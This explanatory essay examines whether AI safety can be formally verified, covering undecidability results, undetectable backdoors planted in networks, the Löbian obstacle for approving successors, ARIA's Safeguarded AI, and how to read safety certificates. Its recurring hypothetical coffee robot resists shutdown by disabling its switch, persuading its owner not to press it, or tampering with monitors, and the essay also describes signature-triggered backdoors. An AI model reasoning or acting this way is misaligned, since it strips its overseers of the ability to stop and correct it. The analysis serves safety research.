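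Any question about what a program does in its first T steps is decidable, since one can run the program for T steps. But no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that answers well before the limit will be wrong about that program. A program with m bits of memory can run for about 2ᵐ steps before it repeats itself, so an infallible checker may need about that long. It also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues argued informally that verifying any computer requires a bigger one.

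These results describe worst cases. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from specially designed programs and isn't typical. He adds that a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program, as long as it has a checkable list that contains all the programs it must admit and none that it must refuse. For the off switch, the list might contain only robots that run an approved stop routine before every action.

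### Complexity is not the same as danger

A third preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), starts from the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A program that prints a million random digits usually can't be much shorter than the digits themselves.

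Hasan encodes one interaction as a string x, made up of an input, the system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem says that for any sound proof system and any sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

To prove this, suppose the system could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n. For any such n, a program could go through all possible proofs until it found a proof that K(x) > n for some x, then print that x. The program needs only the proof system's rules and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, so x has a description shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

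Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. But the limit Gregory Chaitin established in 1974 only prevents the system from proving that a string is complex, K(x) > n. Proving that the string complies with the policy, P(x), may still be easy. Suppose the last bit of the string records whether the robot stopped, and the policy requires that bit to be 1. Half of all strings comply, which is more than enough to meet Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are common. A verifier can certify every one of them by reading the last bit, however complex the rest is.

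Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on one verifier for everything. This may be useful, but it wouldn't avoid the limit he describes, because he defines certification as the existence of a proof that a fixed checker accepts, and the attached proof would have to pass such a checker too. The theorem also covers only single interactions, so it doesn't establish whether an agent will ever resist shutdown.

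### Never, or not very often

Nayebi claims in Proposition 5 that a randomized algorithm can verify safety efficiently if the check covers only a limited number of steps, H. An agent counts as safe if the probability that it misbehaves within H steps is exactly 0. The claimed running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

The proof estimates the probability by running the agent many times and adding random noise for privacy. It guarantees only that the estimate is within 1/2 of the true value, and it approves the agent if the estimate is below 1/4. A robot that cuts the wire in one run out of ten would get an estimate of about 0.1 and pass. More runs would make this wrong result more certain. The guarantee is also too weak to prevent the opposite error, since a robot that never misbehaves could get an estimate of 0.4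 and fail.

Choosing a better threshold wouldn't rescue the proposition. Suppose a robot picks random values for the variables in a 3-SAT puzzle and cuts the wire if they solve it. Puzzles of this kind are also used to show that verifying networks is NP-complete. The probability of misbehaviour is 0 exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient algorithm for Nayebi's problem would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle efficiently, which almost all experts believe is impossible, even for algorithms that make random choices.

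Sampling fails on such a robot because the probability that it cuts the wire can be tiny without being 0. If the puzzle has 50 variables and one solution, the robot cuts the wire in about one run out of 10¹⁵. By the 3/n rule, excluding that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without a cut.

The November 2025 version contains this proof, and the abstract of Nayebi's newest version still claims that safety over a finite horizon can be certified in randomized polynomial time. A weaker claim would be correct, namely that thirty runs without misbehaviour are enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a robot that misbehaves in at least a tenth of runs.

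### Finite systems that are still out of reach

A computer checking a billion inputs per second would take about 40 trillion years to check every possible 100-bit input to a network. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the number of cases is closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 cases would take a million such computers 38 years. Larger numbers of cases need proofs that cover many inputs at once.

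Cryptography suggests that for some networks, nobody can find such a proof efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer. One of the paper's constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so testing is practically useless. A robot built this way could obey its off switch except when its camera sees a pattern that only its maker can produce.

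Someone reading that network's code might notice the part that checks signatures. For certain simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hid a backdoor in the supposedly random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

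A sound verifier never approves the network with the backdoor. If an efficient, sound verifier often approved honest networks of the same type, its approval would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. So it has to reject nearly all the honest ones too. This applies only to the types of network in the theorem and to specifications that the backdoor violates. A customer can avoid the problem by controlling the training or by choosing a type of network that is easier to verify.

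Planning can be undecidable even when the world has finitely many states. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that if an agent sees only part of the state and has no time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The agent's memory of what it has seen and done can grow without limit, so it has to distinguish infinitely many situations.

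A coffee robot cannot see whether its owner is near the switch, and disabling the switch is worth 9. A verifier might try to determine whether any plan that leaves the switch alone is worth more. The general version of this question is undecidable when the plans have no time limit.

But if later rewards count for less, the verifier can calculate the value as precisely as necessary. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, and no step earns or loses more than 10. Then everything after the first 1,150 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. The calculation may take impractically long, but in principle it settles every case except those where the two values are almost equal. A specification that allows a tolerance is therefore easier to verify here than one that requires exact equality.

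### Proving that a successor is safe

A corrigible agent should build only successors that also accept shutdown. Suppose the agent may install new software only if it can prove that the software is safe. The new software will take an action only if it can prove, from the same axioms, that the action is safe. The old software cannot predict all these actions, so the obvious approach is to prove that any action the new software proves to be safe is safe.

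Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, explain why this fails. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if a system T containing arithmetic can prove

"if T proves A, then A is true",

then T can already prove A. It follows from Gödel's result about consistency. Suppose T can prove the quoted statement, and add "A is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove A. But this is the same as proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because adding "A is false" causes a contradiction only if T proves A. By Gödel's result, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So adding "A is false" does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves A.

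Let A be the statement "cutting the wire is safe". If the robot could prove the general principle about its successor, it could prove the principle for A. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that cutting the wire is safe. A robot with sound axioms therefore cannot prove the general principle for a successor that uses the same axioms.

An AI system can prove that a successor with weaker axioms is sound. If each system in a series can prove this of the one below it, a robot that starts at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98. But the levels eventually run out, and each new version can prove less than the one before, whereas people usually want upgrades to be more capable.

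Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss several partial remedies, including infinite series of systems in which each can approve the next and there is no lowest level. These remedies show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but the systems are artificial and have drawbacks. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) uses probability instead of proof. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own later estimates. The algorithm develops this trust only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and a high probability of safety is weaker than a proof.

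The obstacle also doesn't apply to every proof about a successor. The robot, or a person checking it, can prove a specific fact about the new code, such as that it runs the same stop routine before every action and has no instruction that could change the routine. The proof holds even if the successor later proves something false. But the old software must be able to follow how the new software guarantees that fact, so it can't approve an upgrade whose safety depends on reasoning that only the successor can do.

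## Judging a claim that safety has been proved

Despite these limits, engineers can still design a system around its proof. Some researchers want to require this of the most capable AI systems, while critics doubt that a proof can cover enough of the physical world. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system will receive a certificate, which contains the finished proof and its specification, world model and assumptions. They will then have to work out what the certificate establishes.

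### The case for requiring proofs

Omohundro, whose chess robot helped start the debate about self-preservation, is one of the main advocates of proving AI systems safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the point that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Even a small program can check a proof, such as their example of a 300-line checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write both a program and its proof, as long as they supply the checker and control the specification.

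In 1998, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that running it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer chips that run only this kind of software, and drones and DNA synthesizers that act only when given a proof. They expect researchers to produce the programs by training a neural network, extracting the algorithm it has learned, and rewriting that as ordinary code.

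In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated tool turned a network's method for adding numbers into a Python program. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. If the same approach worked on a trained coffee robot, the verifier would have a readable planner and wouldn't need to guess the robot's goal. But Tegmark and Omohundro concede that turning everything a system knows into code may require artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and some researchers say it would be too late by then.

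Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it.

If no proof exists that a closed machine with a known program is safe, the machine has a flaw. This conclusion doesn't depend on Gödel's work, because an exhaustive search would settle the question. But such a search is often impractical, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw. The argument also covers only the machine, not its owner. If no proof exists that a robot never talks its owner out of pressing the switch, then the axioms describing the owner allow it to happen, but the real owner may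 be harder to persuade than those axioms allow for.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a broader research programme. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell, who described the coffee robot. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

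"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a system as guaranteed safe if a verifier has derived a quantitative guarantee from a world model and a safety specification. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proven limit on the probability that it does. It may also be an estimate of that limit, if the estimate approaches the true value as the verifier gets more computing time. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

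Each component has its own rating scale. The last column of the table gives the coffee robot's ratings, assuming that experts have audited the model of its kitchen.

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | Coffee robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | 3: experts have audited the model |
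| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 3: a hand-written rule about one limited property |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: a proof that people can read and check | 10: a line of arithmetic |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The verification of the coffee robot easily meets this standard, but even a perfect proof doesn't make the model of the kitchen more accurate or extend a rule that mentions only the switch to cover persuasion.

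The owner is the hardest part of the kitchen to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that verifiers can prove the specification for a whole range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people will do. This works for a claim such as "the motors stop within a second of the signal", which can hold whatever the owner does, but not for the claim that the robot never talks her out of pressing the switch. A range wide enough to be safe would include an owner who changes her mind as soon as the robot says anything, so the verifier would have to reject every robot that can speak.

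### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics object that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a description of the physical world accurate enough for the result to apply to it. Engineers formally verified part of the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered the computer's internal logic, but it did not rule out a faulty transistor, let alone a failed landing.

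Living things are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues list safe DNA synthesis as one application of their approach, with a proven limit on the risk from each sequence. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that one proposal of this type would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

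An older objection seems weaker. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a safety proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They add that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of a person's cells. Similarly, the coffee robot's verifier can't work out from the laws of motion where the owner left the spare key.

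Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the general objection. First, a verifier can include the model's own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps then meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the chance of failure at each step, is 0.001, the chance of no failure is 99.5 per cent over five steps but only 37 per cent over a thousand. The calculation is correct, but ε has to hold wherever the robot chooses to go. For example, the model may overlook a cupboard where the stop signal doesn't reach. The error would rarely matter if the robot entered the cupboard only by chance, but a robot that gains from missing the signal has a reason to work there.

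Second, they argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker's model may also be encoded in weights that no verifier can interpret.

The third reply is the strongest. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This is a good reason to write certificates, but the assumptions can still be false.

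In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues write that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable ("frontier") systems behave, but that further work may change this. They produced the document around an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark and Russell sat on the planning committee and Dalrymple is among the contributors, so this can't be dismissed as the view of opponents.

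Since then, AI systems have made proofs much easier to write. This helps with the verifier, but much less with the other two components. The networks in the 2026 verification competition were still tiny compared with frontier language models. The assessment therefore still holds for frontier systems, though it applies less to the conventional software around them.

### What Safeguarded AI is building

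The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed until he became its technical adviser. The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI systems act only with a mathematical guarantee. Teams would have tested it on problems such as running energy networks and designing clinical trials.

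ARIA has changed much of this plan. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for systems that control physical processes.

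The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, mainly for cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In September 2026, ARIA opened a further call for software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will attack each finished system.

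This narrower aim has good precedent. Ammann describes HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is evidence that proofs can keep intruders out of software. Containing an AI agent in the same way would limit what it can do, but would not change its incentive to preserve itself.

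### Seven questions for a certificate

Ammann points out that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. People have to read these, and the following questions can help.

1. **Which object did the verifier examine?** It could be the reward code, a planner or one set of weights. The certificate should identify it exactly, for example by a digital fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Ammann stresses that outsiders need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. This is especially difficult with a system that they can reach only over the internet.
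2. **Which specification did it prove?** The formula matters more than its summary in English. "Disable" might mean only cutting the wire, or it might include locking the kitchen door.
3. **Can the claim hold vacuously?** A model checker can search for any policy at all that violates the specification. If the model contains none, the proof reveals nothing about what the robot would choose.
4. **Which worlds and what period does it cover?** The period should be at least as long as the one over which the agent adds up its utility.
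5. **Where do the numbers come from?** The reader needs to know how far each estimate can move before the result changes, and whether the evidence rules out an error that large.
6. **What happens after an update, or if the agent builds a successor?** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for a limited time and shutting them down unless they pass again. An agent that values later rewards then has a reason to influence the next check.
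7. **Who checked the specification?** It should be someone with no stake in the answer. Gekker and colleagues, whose ranking of security measures includes formal verification, disclose that one of them co-founded a company that could benefit from their advice. They gave the disclosure to independent reviewers before the review, which would be a sensible rule for specifications too.

### A certificate for the coffee robot

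Suppose a buyer receives a certificate that reads: "The agent never disables its switch; 5-step horizon; press probability 0.02 a step."

The claim doesn't say what was verified. If it was the planner from the earlier examples, with coffee worth 10 and a loss of 1 for disabling the switch, the certificate is correct for a five-step job. But the robot would still gain 0.96 from being certain to survive, so the certificate doesn't show that the robot has no self-preservation incentive.

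The phrase "5-step horizon" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the first five steps of a longer job. Suppose the job takes 50 steps and the robot can't reach the switch until step six. No robot could disable the switch in the first five steps, so the claim would hold whatever the robot's incentives. Once this robot reaches the switch, working normally is worth about 4 and disabling the switch is worth 9.

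The next table assumes that the job itself takes five steps, and then changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Best option without disabling | Disabling first | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 9.04 | 9 | works normally |
| The job takes a sixth step | 8.86 | 9 | disables the switch |
| The press probability is 0.021 | 8.99 | 9 | disables the switch |
| An update makes coffee worth 11 | 9.94 | 10 | disables the switch |
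| One sentence, at a loss of 0.01, prevents every press | 9.99 | 9 | talks its owner out of pressing |

The result changes if the press probability reaches about 0.0209, so an estimate of 0.02 leaves very little margin for error. If that estimate comes from 20 presses in 1,000 observed steps, the true probability could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.012 and 0.031. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below the limit would take more than 70,000 steps with the same rate of presses.

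The robot may also update the estimate itself. If it divides the number of presses by the number of steps, one more press at the next step makes the estimate 21/1,001, or about 0.02098, which is above the limit. Once someone switches the robot back on, it therefore disables the switch before its next job.

The robot can also avoid shutdown without violating the certificate by sending the persuasive message, which leaves the switch working. Adding the message to the world model would even make the claim easier to prove. The robot would never disable its switch, because 9.99 is more than 9 however many steps the job takes. A more complete model would therefore support a more impressive certificate for a robot that its owner is less likely to stop.

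If the verified object is a trained network, the certificate no longer applies after retraining, because the new weights don't match the fingerprint. The claim also refers only to "its switch", so it doesn't cover any copy that the robot builds.

A more useful certificate would list its conditions: "This planner does not disable the switch in jobs of up to five steps if coffee is worth at most 10, disabling the switch loses at least 1, disabling is the planner's only way to affect a press, and its own estimate of the press probability is at most 0.0208 per step." Someone other than the developer could then check each condition.

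Software could also monitor some of the conditions while the robot works. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this, with a trustworthy backup that takes over if the world model turns out to be wrong. For the coffee robot, the backup could take over before a sixth step. But the monitor would be another way to stop the robot, so the specification would also have to forbid the robot from tampering with the monitor.

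### Weaker claims that people can support now

A limit on the probability of failure is less ambitious than a proof that failure never happens, but often more informative. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, the robot has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of disabling its switch during a 50-step job. If the model has at most a 0.01 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, that adds at most 0.5 percentage points over the job, so the overall limit is 0.6 per cent. A thousand robots doing one job each would then have at most six failures on average.

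Readers can decide whether a stated risk of 0.01 per cent is acceptable, but they cannot judge this from a certificate marked only "safe". The figure itself also needs evidence. A limit based only on tests, such as 3/n after n trials without a failure, does not depend on a world model, but it covers only situations like those in the tests.

Engineers often lower the limit on a system's failure rate by adding a second safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two off switches that each fail once in 1,000 uses would then fail together once in a million. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the switches fail from worn contacts, but not if a robot sabotages them, because a robot that gains from avoiding shutdown has the same reason to disable both.

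A proof about the stop mechanism alone is probably the most valuable one that can be achieved. Dalrymple and colleagues count AI hardware with a provable time limit or remote kill switch among the tasks that don't need a complex specification. Such a proof might show that the motors lose power within half a second of the stop signal, whatever the planner calculates. It would apply to any utility function and any weights, so retraining wouldn't invalidate it, as long as the robot can't alter the mechanism.

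The design can also reduce the incentive to tamper. If the motors run only while a permission signal keeps arriving, cutting the wire stops the robot, so it doesn't get the coffee. The robot would have to forge the signal instead, and cryptography can make that very difficult. But stopping must also be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state before its main controller shuts down.

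If a buyer can have only one certificate, a proof about the stop mechanism would be worth more than the proof about five steps, because it would still apply at the sixth step and after retraining. Neither proof would cover the case where the system persuades its owner not to press the switch.
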